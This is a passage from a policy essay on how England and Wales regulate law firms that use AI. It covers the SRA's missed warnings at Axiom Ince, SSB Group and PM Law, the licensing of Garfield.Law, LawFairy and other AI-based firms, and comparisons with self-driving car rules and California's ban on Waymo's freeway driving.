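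The same could happen with AI. If England and Wales banned outside ownership, the debt-recovery company's investor could sell his shares, set up a separate business that owned the agent, and rent the agent to a firm that the solicitor owned alone. The investor could then raise the rent until the firm had to collect debts more aggressively. The SRA could no longer decide whether to approve him as an owner, though it could still hold the firm accountable for work the firm did through others.

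Licensing investors seems the better choice if the regulator can see how they affect the work. It could do this by comparing each firm's work before and after the investor arrives. Complaint totals won't show the effect, and comparisons between ABSs and other firms are hard to interpret because their work and clients differ. For example, the debt-recovery company's agent might have recovered 85 per cent of the value of undisputed invoices and passed one case in 50 to a solicitor before the investor bought in. If those figures fell to 70 per cent and one in 500 in the year after he arrived, while the invoices stayed much the same, the SRA would have a good reason to ask what he had told the directors to change.

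## Why did regulators miss the failures of licensed firms?

If an investor pushed the debt-recovery company into worse service, the company's figures would show signs of it, but someone at the SRA would have to read them and act. Since 2023, three large SRA-authorised law firms have collapsed, all after the SRA had received warnings. Its investigators had visited each firm at least once without finding the problem.

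### Axiom Ince and SSB Group

The LSB hired Carson McDowell, a law firm in Northern Ireland, to review the first two failures. According to Legal Futures' *Axiom Ince report*, SRA investigators visited Axiom in October 2022 because of concerns about a former employee. The review found that they accepted 12 forged bank statements when they should have obtained written confirmation of the firm's balances from its banks.

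In 2023 Axiom bought two struggling firms, one of them much larger than itself. The SRA had no procedure for assessing a takeover by a firm it had already authorised, and the investigator handling the second purchase apparently did not know about the first. That summer, an investigator felt uneasy after a precautionary visit and continued to investigate. Axiom claimed to have £57 million in client accounts at the State Bank of India, but the bank replied that it held no client accounts for the firm.

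The SRA first acted against three directors of Axiom Ince and let the firm stay open, but it did not make clear to the remaining directors that they should not touch the client money that was left. They paid out £36 million of the £44 million in the account before the SRA closed the firm that October. Some clients got all their money back and others got none. About £64 million had gone from client accounts, according to the Law Society's *Independent review finds SRA handling of Axiom Ince inadequate and ineffective*. The Serious Fraud Office is now prosecuting people linked to the firm (Stone King, 2026).

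SSB Group ran claims in bulk for thousands of people, mostly over cavity wall insulation, and told them they would pay nothing if they lost. It went into administration in January 2024 owing £200 million, and many clients then faced demands for the other side's legal costs, according to New Law Journal's *Solicitors' regulator sanctioned for failures* (2025).

The SRA received more than 100 reports about SSB, around 40 of them before its first forensic investigation in April 2023, according to Legal Futures' *SSB report*. That investigation concluded that the firm was financially stable. SSB then owed £128 million to litigation funders (companies that finance lawsuits), one of which charged 32 per cent a year, according to Legal Futures' *We messed up*. Canadian Lawyer's *UK Legal Services Board sanctions Solicitors Regulation Authority* reports that SRA staff relied too heavily on what SSB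 told them and did not use their legal powers to obtain evidence.

### PM Law's many licences

PM Law was a Sheffield-based group of 12 connected practices. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) closed 11 of them on 4 February 2026 and suspects a fraud of about £40 million, according to Legal Futures' *SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law*. By August, the SRA estimated that claims on its Compensation Fund could reach £31.57 million, according to its letter to Parliament's Justice Committee (Solicitors Regulation Authority, 2026).

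This time the SRA itself commissioned the review, at the LSB's prompting. Jenner & Block's *Serious Event Review* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 SRA employees. Its central finding is "a failure to aggregate information", meaning that the SRA knew a great deal about PM Law but nobody there put it together.

One reason was that the SRA had licensed the firms in the group separately, though they were really a single business. One partnership employed the group's IT and accounts staff and held its loans. The chief executive was also the compliance officer for finance in every firm but one, the sort of double role that the SRA's paused rule 8.4 is meant to restrict. The group traded under 26 names, taken from practices it had bought.

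The SRA's database did not connect the histories of these firms. When somebody complained about Litkraft Solicitors, a trading name of a group firm called 3M Law, the caseworker wrote that there was "no relevant regulatory history". In fact the SRA was already investigating 3M Law and had commissioned a visit to it.

One investigator did work out the connection by looking up PM Law's finance compliance officer, tracing that person's employment history to the other firms, and then checking Companies House, the public register of companies. The officer's SRA record led to a group that was not apparent from the SRA's records of the firms themselves. This is a practical argument for registering named individuals even where the firm has the primary duty.

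### Growth by acquisition

After Axiom, the SRA paid more attention to "accumulators", firms that grow by buying others. Its staff put PM Law Limited, the main firm in the PM Law group, on a list of accumulators in January 2024. They took it off in July because one of the two purchases that had put it there was more than a year old by then. Jenner & Block point out that the SRA's definition covered whole groups. The PM Law group had bought five practices in about 18 months, so it should have stayed on the list until around March 2025.

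A month after the removal, the SRA's intelligence staff rated PM Law Limited "High Risk". The rating did not appear in the database, and there was no rule for what should follow from it. Staff from several departments discussed the firm at a meeting in September 2024 and agreed three follow-up tasks, but the firm was never on the agenda again.

Jenner & Block also argue that a firm can still be in danger after it stops buying other firms. Merging their ledgers, client accounts and staff takes time, and the strain may be worst after the last purchase.

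According to the review, the SRA inspected all 20 firms that were on the list between October 2023 and May 2024. PM Law Limited was on the list from January 2024, yet the review's chronology shows no such inspection until March 2025, and the review does not explain why. Most of the 20 inspections found nothing serious, which helped persuade the SRA to stop inspecting accumulators automatically. But PM Law's inspection followed the same kind of programme and also found nothing, so the clean results may partly reflect weak inspections.

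### Complaints that nobody added up

The SRA received about two reports a month on the group in the first half of 2024, then eight in July and 12 in October. Roughly a third of the reports before October 2024 involved minor problems with client money. Staff usually asked the firm what had happened and closed the case when they got an answer. In one case, one of the group's firms had held on to £155,000 from a property transaction instead of paying off a mortgage. The firm blamed an error in its banking system, and the SRA took no further action.

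In August 2024 other SRA staff visited PM Law Limited for a review of compliance officers. The finance officer had not read the SRA's guidance on what to report, and the firm had not told the SRA about any of the 15 breaches its staff had reported internally over three years. Nobody had told the visiting SRA staff about the rise in complaints, and they rated the firm "Good" on most measures.

That November an investigation manager had the live complaints put into a table and asked for an urgent forensic investigation. Colleagues in two other teams agreed the case looked urgent. The forensic team's duty manager refused and ordered a non-urgent "precautionary" visit instead, because the firm had explained its problems and produced an action plan. The duty manager had not looked at the table or checked the firm's history.

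Caseworkers and investigators each relied on the other team to find out whether a pattern in the complaints meant anything. Caseworkers treated the investigators' coming visit as a reason not to pursue individual complaints. One caseworker noticed the pattern but wrote that the investigators would be looking at the firm. The investigator who visited in March 2025 followed a standard programme for fast-growing firms, which did not require a detailed look at the complaints.

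### Explanations that nobody checked

The SRA had already carried out one forensic investigation of PM Law. In March 2021 a former employee alleged that a group firm had kept clients' money and moved funds between unrelated cases. The SRA did not visit until February 2023. A second investigator, who was helping with the accounts, queried £1.1 million of "unrepresented items" and several unexplained adjustments. Jenner & Block found no evidence that anyone pursued these questions with the firm. The SRA told the former employee that it had found "no issues of concern".

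The investigator who visited in 2025 did not know about the earlier investigation. PM Law told the investigator that it had paid about £400,000 for one practice and nothing up front for the others. The investigator later obtained purchase agreements showing a total price of about £590,000 for four other practices, but did not ask the firm about the difference. The investigator also did not question a £2 million transfer on 30 December 2024 from a client account to the firm's own account and then to another client account. The SRA closed the case in May 2025 with no concerns.

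The investigator did confirm the balances directly with the bank, which was the most important check the SRA had introduced after Axiom. This didn't reveal the shortage because a bank can confirm how much client money a firm holds, but not how much the firm owes its clients. Suppose a firm owes its clients £17 million and has £12 million in its client accounts. The bank will correctly confirm the £12 million. If the firm removes £5 million from its list of what it owes each client, its records will match the bank's figure.

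Around the time the group closed, a PM Law representative said that he had edited the bank balances for the first investigation, and that for the second "I just edited the matter listing". To test that list, an investigator would have to ask clients how much money the firm was holding for them. The investigator should choose those clients from the case files, because any clients the firm had deleted would be missing from the list.

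### Waiting for an investigator

The last chance came in July 2025, when the majority owner of 3M Law told the SRA that payments of over £100,000 had left the firm's account without his knowledge, that he could not see its financial records, and that clients' damages had gone into the wrong account. Some staff suspected a quarrel between business partners. By the end of September, the investigator on the case had concluded that it was more than a quarrel and asked for a visit.

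The forensic team accepted the request on 9 October and classed it as "high risk" rather than "urgent". The team aims to have someone at the firm within three days in urgent cases, but high-risk cases have no deadline. The team assigned an investigator on 30 January 2026, and the group collapsed a few days later.

The forensic team has 49 members. Between October and January it took on 21 new investigations and 10 or 11 interventions, while its managers spent a day a week helping to sort incoming complaints. After SSB failed, the SRA's leaders had told the team to prioritise firms that handle consumer claims in bulk, because they wanted to avoid a similar failure. This probably slowed the investigation that might have exposed the next failure.

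Carson McDowell recommended that firms not go "many years" without a visit, according to Legal Futures. Visiting each of the roughly 9,000 firms in England and Wales every five years would mean about 1,800 visits a year. The forensic team could not make nearly that many, so most firms would need shorter visits from other staff or supervision based on the data they send in.

### Was outside ownership to blame?

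The three failures do not suggest that ABSs are the common factor. The table uses the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* and its notices on *Axiom Ince Limited* (2023) and *PM Law Limited* (2026).

| Firm | Was it an ABS? | Main harm | What the SRA concluded from an earlier visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom Ince | No | Missing client money | Accepted forged bank statements in 2022 |
| SSB Group | Yes | Badly handled claims that left clients with legal costs | Financially stable (April 2023) |
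| PM Law | Five of the 11 closed firms were ABSs and six were not | Suspected fraud on client money | No concerns (2023 and 2025) |

PM Law Limited, which held most of the group's client files, was one of the six traditional firms. Three cases are also far too few to compare failure rates, even if the SRA had investigated all of them equally well.

The first punishments give a misleading impression of who was responsible. The SRA has disqualified two non-solicitor directors of SSB, both of whom it found dishonest. SSB's solicitor directors were still under investigation when Legal Futures published *SRA disqualifies "dishonest" non-solicitor directors of SSB Group*. The SRA has also disqualified PM Law's head of finance for fabricating account balances, among other things. In a letter to the Justice Committee, it explained that it could act against him more quickly because he was not a solicitor.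 Non-lawyers may therefore make up most of the early cases, whoever was most to blame.

SSB's debts suggest a gap in the ownership rules, because making a loan does not make a lender an owner. A firm paying 32 per cent interest may be under more pressure to take on weak claims than one with a patient shareholder.

### How the LSB responded

In May 2025 the Legal Services Board issued binding directions for the first time. It gave the Solicitors Regulation Authority 12 months to improve its governance, handling of risk, authorisation of firms, protection of client money, oversight of takeovers and readiness to act early. In March 2026 the Board added a public censure and performance targets because of SSB.

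The consultancy Berkeley Partnership then checked the SRA's progress on the directions in *LSB Section 32 Directions* (2026). It rated 48 of the SRA's 60 planned steps as fully met and five as partly met. The other seven were not yet due or depended on outside approval. However, it found too little evidence to conclude that the new procedures led the SRA to identify risks earlier or protect consumers better.

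The PM Law case shows why counting completed steps is not enough, since the investigator there performed the bank check correctly. The SRA would learn more by having a second team re-inspect a random sample of firms that had just passed inspection. It could also publish the number of days between a serious warning and the first visit.

In September 2026 the Legal Services Board (LSB) decided to keep the directions in force. Its *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers* put the client money lost at Axiom Ince and PM Law at about £100 million. The LSB said it expected to set more targets, and it also wants more frequent independent checks on whether the reforms work. Solicitors and firms will pay an extra £25 million for those reforms, according to Legal Futures' *Oversight regulator steps up pressure on SRA in wake of PM Law*.

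The reform of takeover rules is still incomplete. The SRA plans to make firms notify it of mergers and acquisitions without needing its approval, and *SRA asked* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that the regulator has been questioned about why it will not go further. The PM Law case suggests that notification may not be enough. The SRA already knew about several of the group's purchases, but nobody was combining the information, so another notice might also have gone unused. A duty to approve each purchase would have required somebody to review it and make a decision, though the SRA would need more staff to do this well.

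### Theft and faulty service

Axiom Ince and PM Law are mainly cases of suspected theft or fraud, in which somebody hid the evidence. An AI agent is more likely to cause the kind of harm SSB's clients suffered, where a firm repeats the same poor work across thousands of cases. The debt-recovery company's directors could still steal money passing through its bank account, so the SRA would need to check that account as it would any other. But if the agent threatens customers who have already paid, there may be no missing money or lie to detect, so the company could pass even a perfect inspection of its accounts.

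The SRA's forensic team is not set up to find that sort of fault. Its investigators learn the rules on client money and get three days' training in comparing a firm's ledgers with its bank statements. Most are not qualified forensic accountants, let alone software testers. To inspect the debt-recovery company properly, the SRA would need someone who could run the agent on test cases and understand the results.

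### What AI agents would make harder

PM Law's 26 trading names confused the SRA even though the firms shared owners and managers. AI agents could create a similar problem among firms with no such connection. Suppose 40 debt-recovery companies rent the same agent, which misreads payments by standing order, and the SRA receives two complaints about each company. Each company truthfully replies that it had a software fault and has corrected the customers' accounts. A caseworker who sees only two complaints might reasonably close the case, and nobody would notice that the same agent had caused all 80.

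Looking up a compliance officer's other jobs would not reveal this link. The SRA would need to record which AI system and version each firm uses, then search complaints by system as well as by firm.

Delay would also do more harm when a firm uses AI agents. The forensic team took 113 days to assign an investigator to 3M Law after accepting the case. In that time, an agent that sends 2,000 letters a day would send 226,000, including 2,260 faulty ones if 1 per cent were wrong.

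An AI company can also grow without buying other firms. PM Law's purchases at least gave the SRA dates and documents to examine, whereas the debt-recovery company could take on ten times as many cases by paying for more computing power. That growth would not put it on a list of accumulators, so the SRA could instead require it to report whenever its monthly caseload doubled.

### What logs and automatic reports could improve

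In other respects an AI agent should be easier to investigate than PM Law was. If the company keeps full logs, they will record each letter and the payment data the agent used to write it. When the company blames a false threat on a late bank feed, an investigator can check that explanation against that day's data and every other letter sent the same day.

The edited client list is a reason not to trust those logs if the company can alter them. An outside body could receive a copy of each entry as the agent creates it. The SRA should also compare some entries with the letters customers received, for the same reason that it should ask clients about their balances.

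The company could also automatically send the SRA weekly counts of the demands that customers disputed and the demands it withdrew, so the SRA would not have to wait as long for individual complaints to build up. The dashboards the SRA introduced in November 2025 bring together a firm's history, but they do not alert anyone when reports pass a set number, and they still do not link firms in a group.

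At PM Law, staff had noticed the danger and an official "High Risk" rating changed very little, so more data would not have been enough. For an AI agent, the SRA could decide in advance what action a bad figure will trigger. A condition on the debt-recovery company's licence might require the agent to stop threatening court action if customers successfully disputed more than one in 200 demands for two weeks running. The company could restart the threats once an independent tester had found and checked the repair. This would give customers some protection even if every SRA investigator was busy.

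## How have AI-run law firms been licensed so far?

Garfield.Law, the first AI-based law firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised, has no such condition on its licence. Its entry in the SRA's register lists only general terms, none of which mentions AI. Garfield does much the same work as the debt-recovery company, so it is the best guide to how the SRA would treat that business. The SRA licensed a company with a named solicitor behind it, and seems to have relied on the company's own design to limit what the AI can do.

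### How a claim goes through Garfield

Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded Garfield with Daniel Long, a physicist, after seeing his brother-in-law, a plumber, write off unpaid bills.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield takes a debt through the small claims court. The user uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the debt is too old to claim, uses Companies House records to see whether the debtor is solvent, and advises the user whether they have a claim. It can then send a polite reminder for £2 or a letter before action (the formal warning that comes before a court claim) for £7.50. If the debtor replies, Garfield drafts a response. If the dispute continues, it can issue the claim, ask for judgment when the debtor does not respond, and prepare the documents for trial. Garfield tells debtors in its letters that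 they are dealing with an AI system.

The software combines an expert system with a large language model. The expert system follows rules written in advance, in this case the rules of court procedure. The language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, helps to create documents. Young told Thomas that the expert system has overall control, which greatly reduces the number of "hallucinations", or invented facts and cases. This makes sense for small claims, where the order of steps is mostly fixed. If the expert system selects a letter before action as the next step, the language model may still write a bad letter, but it can't start a lawsuit instead.

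### The SRA's review

The SRA spent eight months examining the product, the people and the risks. According to its announcement, it sought reassurance that Garfield could check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It granted the licence on 14 March 2025 and announced it on 6 May.

The announcement describes several safeguards. Garfield needs the client's approval before each step. The system can't propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. The firm must carry insurance, and named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces. The SRA also expected closer oversight of the first claims.

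The SRA requires every firm it licenses to have insurance and accountable solicitors. The client's approval and the ban on case law are specific to Garfield, but neither appears among the terms on the register. They seem to be features of the product that the SRA checked before granting the licence. If Garfield later let its system cite cases, the SRA might have to argue that the firm no longer had effective controls, rather than that it had broken a specific condition.

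Garfield's licence is also much broader than its service, covering five of the six reserved legal activities, including probate work and appearing in court. Daniel Lundqvist, an officer of the International Bar Association's technology law committee, told Thomas that the SRA permits AI-led services only in "narrow, standardised areas of law". That fairly describes what Garfield does, but the register doesn't confine the firm to debt claims, and Young has already mentioned housing disrepair as a possible next step. Writing the main safeguards into the licence would be safer, because the firm would then need the SRA's agreement to remove them.

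### Who checks Garfield's work?

Garfield is less autonomous than the agent at the debt-recovery company because clients approve each step. Each client has to read only their own letters, which avoids part of the problem of one solicitor having to read 2,000 a day. The client is also the person most likely to know whether a customer has paid.

But a plumber can't be expected to notice that a letter misstates the law. Young explained that the client supplies the facts, while the system supplies the knowledge of procedure and the recommendations. Client approval also does little to protect the person said to owe the money, because a client who wants to frighten a customer may approve a letter that goes too far.

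Young is the chief executive and holds both compliance posts. He said in Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law* that he was checking everything before it went out and would later move to sampling, with more checks where the risk was higher. In April 2026 he told Thomas that a lawyer still checked documents created with a language model before the firm issued them. Two months later, Robbie (2026) reported in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* that no lawyer had overseen the pre-trial work in Garfield's first trial. Young is better placed than Robbie to know, but the firm may have changed its practice between the two accounts.

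The SRA's paused rule 8.4 would restrict chief executives who also hold compliance posts, but Garfield is probably too small for it to apply. The threshold is a turnover of £600,000 in a single year, and Garfield's first 600 or so claims would have brought in only £240,000 even at £400 each. The reason for the rule still applies, because Young must report any serious fault in a product that he helped to design and that his company depends on.

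### The trial in Wandsworth

In June 2026 Garfield won its first trial. Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, sued a hospitality business for £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield drafted the letters, filed the claim, managed the exchange of evidence, and prepared four witness statements and the trial bundles. The business hired solicitors and a barrister and counterclaimed. After a three-hour hearing, Wandsworth County Court awarded Taquidir the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim.

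Shortly before the trial, Garfield instructed a junior barrister, Dominic Li, who made the oral submissions and cross-examined witnesses. Taquidir paid about £400 in AI fees, and Li's fee may have been extra.

The trial was a reasonable test of Garfield's paperwork, because the other side had lawyers with good reason to look for faults in it. But it was only one case, and Taquidir may have had the stronger claim. Garfield says it has processed more than 600 claims and recovered nearly £500,000, or about £800 per claim. Most of its disputes settled before trial, so judges never examined the documents in many of them. A debtor who receives a convincing letter may pay even if the letter is wrong.

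### LawFairy's fixed rules

The SRA authorised LawFairy in February 2026. Some later reports date this to 2025, but the firm announced its authorisation on 24 February 2026, and the Law Gazette reported that it was granted that month.

Reports also differ on whether LawFairy uses AI to give advice. Thomas writes that it delivers legal services entirely through AI, while Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* says it applies coded rules that always produce the same result from the same facts. The second description is more accurate. According to LawFairy (2026), generative AI creates the interface that users see, but only the rules decide the legal outcome. The founder, Raj Panasar, prefers not to call the system AI.

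LawFairy assesses whether people qualify for British visas, settlement and citizenship, and charges individuals £149 for a report. If a visa requires a salary of £40,000 and an applicant earns £39,500, the program compares the two figures, determines that she does not qualify and records which rule she failed. A language model would probably get this right too, but it might give a different answer if she reworded the question.

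Panasar told Legal Futures that immigration lawyers and others had tested the system thousands of times, and that it therefore needs no ongoing supervision. This seems too confident, because LawFairy must have an effective system for supervising clients' matters, like any other firm the SRA licenses, and immigration rules change often. Panasar himself told Artificial Lawyer that salary thresholds had risen sharply and settlement periods had doubled (*LawFairy 'Technology-Only Law Firm' Gets Regulatory Approval*, 2026). If somebody enters a new threshold incorrectly, the program will give the same wrong answer to everyone the threshold affects. But the firm could find all of those people by searching its records for that rule, which would be much harder if 30 solicitors had each misremembered the figure.

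Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas about a harder problem. The program may not recognise that a case involves an exception or a discretion that nobody coded. LawFairy says it passes on cases that need judgement, such as those about the right to family life. It can do this only if its questions bring out the fact that makes the case unusual.

LawFairy's first completed consumer case went well, but a solicitor did part of the work. Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, reports that an adviser had prepared a Swiss man's application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy identified the right one and referred him the same day to a solicitor at another firm. She found further unresolved issues and handled the application until it was approved in September 2026. LawFairy supplied the story, and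 one happy client is little evidence of how often the program is wrong.

### Newer firms

Conclusive Legal, which opened on 24 November 2026, uses AI in a more conventional way. According to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026), a language model produces first drafts from a library of trusted sources, and a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. The founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, said this left "no room" for hallucinations, which is hard to believe because a model can misread a trusted source. She also described a useful test in which the system found 151 of 152 problems planted in a document. The result would be more informative if we also knew how many harmless clauses the system wrongly flagged.

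The table compares the three firms.

| Firm | What decides the legal position | Who checks the work | Price of a first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield.Law | Fixed rules that control a language model | The client, and a lawyer if the model helped create the document | £7.50 for a letter before action |
| LawFairy | Fixed rules | Lawyers tested the rules in advance | £149 for an eligibility report |
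| Conclusive Legal | A solicitor working from an AI draft | A solicitor | £795 for a letter before action and a 30-minute call |

Conclusive's letter costs 106 times as much as Garfield's. Its cases are larger and more complicated, and the price includes time with a solicitor, so the difference reflects more than the cost of checking. Still, it suggests why a firm that charges £7.50 a letter would want its lawyers to read fewer of them.

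More firms are on the way. Rose (2026) reports in *AI-native US firm opening in London as part of global expansion* that an American company which set up a law firm around its AI system has made its first British hire. Legal Futures also mentions two "AI-native" conveyancing firms, Keith and Farringdon.

Thomas reported in April 2026 that no other jurisdiction had followed the SRA in authorising AI-enabled firms. Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026) likewise found no licensed equivalent of Garfield in Australia. Thomas's claim may be too strong for Arizona, where an AI company can own a law firm whose lawyers use its software. In Utah, the most innovative candidate never opened.

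### A licence for the company, not the software

The Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm* argues that the SRA authorised Garfield for the architecture of its AI assistant rather than the strength of its lawyers. This is partly right, because the SRA examined the product closely. But the licence belongs to Garfield.Law Limited, and the register lists Young as head of both legal practice and finance. The register doesn't identify the software or its version, so the entry wouldn't change if Garfield replaced its language model.

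The distinction between company and software is especially clear at LawFairy because it consists of two companies. LawFairy Services Limited holds the licence and serves clients. LawFairy Limited, which the SRA has not authorised, develops the technology and licenses it to LawFairy Services. A coding mistake could therefore begin in a company that the SRA does not regulate, but LawFairy Services would still be accountable for the resulting advice.

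None of these firms has a licence for an AI agent that acts on its own. Garfield's clients approve each step, LawFairy produces reports and passes harder cases to people, and Conclusive's solicitors check every document. The debt-recovery company wants its agent to write to customers, negotiate with them and threaten them without asking anyone first. The SRA might license that, but these cases are weak evidence that it would.

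### Is human review becoming a risk?

Young would like to rely less on human checks. He told Thomas that lawyers rarely have to change anything Garfield produces and that the "human-in-the-loop" may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

He could be right, because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose Garfield produces 1,000 documents and 10 are wrong. A lawyer reads them all, corrects six of the 10 and spoils two good ones, perhaps by misreading a date. Six faulty documents go out instead of 10, so the review helped. Now suppose the software improves until only one document in 1,000 is wrong. If the lawyer is as careful as before, she has a 60 per cent chance of correcting it but still spoils two others. On average 2.4 faulty documents go out, compared with one without her review.

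Young's evidence does not show that Garfield has reached this point. A lawyer will rarely change anything if the documents are nearly perfect or if she has stopped reading them carefully. Garfield could find out which is the case by planting errors in some of the documents its lawyers review, much as Conclusive did to test its software.

The disagreement with the SRA is smaller than it sounds. The SRA's guidance on supervision already accepts sampling for low-risk, standardised work. The SRA insists that a named solicitor remain responsible for the results, but Young could stop reading most of the documents and still be responsible for them. It also seems fair to hold him responsible. A solicitor employed by the debt-recovery company might have to answer for settings she could not change, whereas Young runs the company and can change Garfield whenever he likes.

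Lund doubts whether complaint systems are ready for cases in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. The problem may be smaller than he fears when clients seek compensation. Suppose LawFairy applies an outdated salary threshold and tells a woman that she qualifies for a visa. The Home Office refuses her application, and she loses her fee and a job offer. She can complain to LawFairy Services, and then to the Legal Ombudsman, without identifying a solicitor who misread her case. The firm must have insurance, and the program's record should show which rule caused the error.

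Lund's doubt applies more strongly to discipline. The lawyer who approved that rule may have been right to do so two years earlier, and Panasar may have had a sensible process for updating its rules, which failed once. The SRA could ask whether the firm's controls were adequate, but it might not find any individual who deserved punishment. This is a reason to give the firm the primary duty, and also to require a named person to keep the rules up to date, so that someone is responsible before anything goes wrong.

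Investigators may also find it harder to work out why Garfield made a mistake, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The firm would need to keep the original inputs and drafts as well as the final letters.

### Legal AI without a licence

All of these protections apply only to licensed companies, and many companies that give legal help do not need a licence because their work is not reserved. Anyone may generally tell an employee whether her dismissal was unfair or help a tenant write to his landlord. Immigration is an exception, because advisers need authorisation even though the work is not reserved. Rose (2026), in *Immigration firm wins appeal against licence removal*, describes a firm that nearly lost its licence for falling below the expected standards.

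In late 2026 the government gave Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights four examples of companies that use AI to improve access to justice: LawFairy, amicable, Valla and Contend. Rose (2026), in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*, points out that the last three are unregulated. Valla helps with employment disputes, amicable helps with divorces, and Contend has an AI assistant that explains people's rights and helps them prepare legal documents.

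Clients of these three have less protection than LawFairy's if something goes wrong. The SRA has not approved the owners or the compliance officers, and does not require insurance. Clients generally can't complain to the Legal Ombudsman. They can still sue, but few people will do that over a bad letter. There is no evidence here that the three give worse advice than LawFairy, and the Ministry of Justice did nothing improper by praising them.

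The boundary has little to do with how much harm a mistake could cause. A company needs a licence to conduct a £200 debt claim in court, but not to advise an employee on whether she has a claim. If that advice wrongly convinces her that she has none, she may miss the deadline for bringing it and lose thousands of pounds. The rule made more sense when most people who wanted detailed legal advice had to find a lawyer, who was regulated anyway. An AI company can now give unreserved advice to very large numbers of people without employing a lawyer.

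Some companies choose to be licensed. In a case unrelated to AI, *The commercial law firm that came in from the cold* (Legal Futures) describes Legal Clarity, a Birmingham company that had drafted legal documents without a licence since 2007 before becoming an ABS. Amicable is setting up a regulated firm. *Platform eyes ABS licence in bid to plug advice gap for renters* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that an online service already giving renters free legal advice has applied for a licence. A licence lets these companies do reserved work and may reassure clients. But a voluntary scheme is likely to attract the more careful companies and miss the ones that most need watching.

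Requiring a licence for all legal advice would go too far, because it would cover charities and free websites and might leave people who can't afford a solicitor without help. A narrower rule could cover companies that use AI to advise large numbers of people on decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as whether to give up a claim. It could at least require these companies to carry insurance and join an ombudsman scheme, even if they did not go through an eight-month review.

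Letters before a claim probably fall outside the present boundary of reserved work, so the debt-recovery company could give up its licence, stop going to court and let the agent keep sending threats. If customers paid because they believed a claim would follow, the company might lose little income. The customer who had already paid would receive the same false letter but could no longer report the company to the SRA as a licensed firm.

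## Where do other licences for autonomous systems put responsibility?

The debt-recovery company could give up its licence and keep sending letters, but a company that runs driverless cars needs permission to use the road. Driverless cars are therefore a clearer test of company licensing than legal advice is. Utah's trials of AI prescribing and Britain's rules for bank executives look more like the regime for law firms, because they combine duties on companies with duties on individuals.

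### Self-driving cars in Britain

Drivers have traditionally been responsible for almost everything their cars do. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides that responsibility between companies and the person in the driver's seat.

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. This will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Cars that can travel empty or with only freight also need a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" to oversee them, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. One organisation can fill both roles, or two can split them (Mayer Brown, 2024).

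If somebody in the car could take control but is letting it drive itself, the Act calls that person the user-in-charge. She is generally not guilty of an offence for the way the car drives. If it runs a red light, the government can take regulatory action against the self-driving entity. She must still take over when the car signals her to and gives her enough time, and she keeps a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

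The immunity applies only if someone has already decided that the car doesn't need watching. The safety driver in the Uber case would not have qualified, because her job was to watch a car that was still on trial. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorisation must specify how the self-driving feature switches on and off, and where and in what circumstances it can drive. The government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A driver on an approved motorway would therefore know when she could stop paying attention. Nobody has told the solicitor at the debt-recovery company which of the agent's letters she can safely leave unchecked, and she may have to answer for all of them.

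An earlier Act, from 2018, deals with compensation. When a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to find out whether a sensor or a line of code failed. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

The government can also vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. According to CMS, it can issue a notice against a company that breaks a requirement, even if road users suffer only "inconvenience" or "annoyance" as a result. A customer who received a false threat from the debt agent would easily meet that test. Individuals have a small role too, since regulations can require each company to nominate someone responsible for the safety information it gives the government.

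Most of this is not yet in force. The Act created a framework, but Gardner notes in *Automated Vehicles Act* that operator licensing still needed detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with pilots of taxi-like services from spring 2026. Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act*, an entry updated in September 2026, still describes full implementation as yet to come. The division of responsibility is clear in the text, but no British court has had to apply it to a serious crash.

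### California and Waymo

California has much more experience. Its Department of Motor Vehicles gives companies permits to test driverless cars and to deploy them. The passenger in the back seat has no duties. The company must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the company a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule, because there is no driver to ticket.

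On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department acted because the cars kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

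The restriction applied to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so Waymo couldn't continue its freeway trips by calling them tests. The company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides because of safety problems.

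The DMV imposed the bar six days after the Highway 101 incident. The SRA's forensic team took 113 days just to assign an investigator to 3M Law. The comparison is a bit unfair to the SRA, because passers-by can see and film a car in a construction zone but can't see a missing client balance. But the DMV's sanction was also convenient, because it could stop the dangerous activity while leaving the cars on city streets, without the DMV having to find the engineer responsible or wait for somebody to get hurt.

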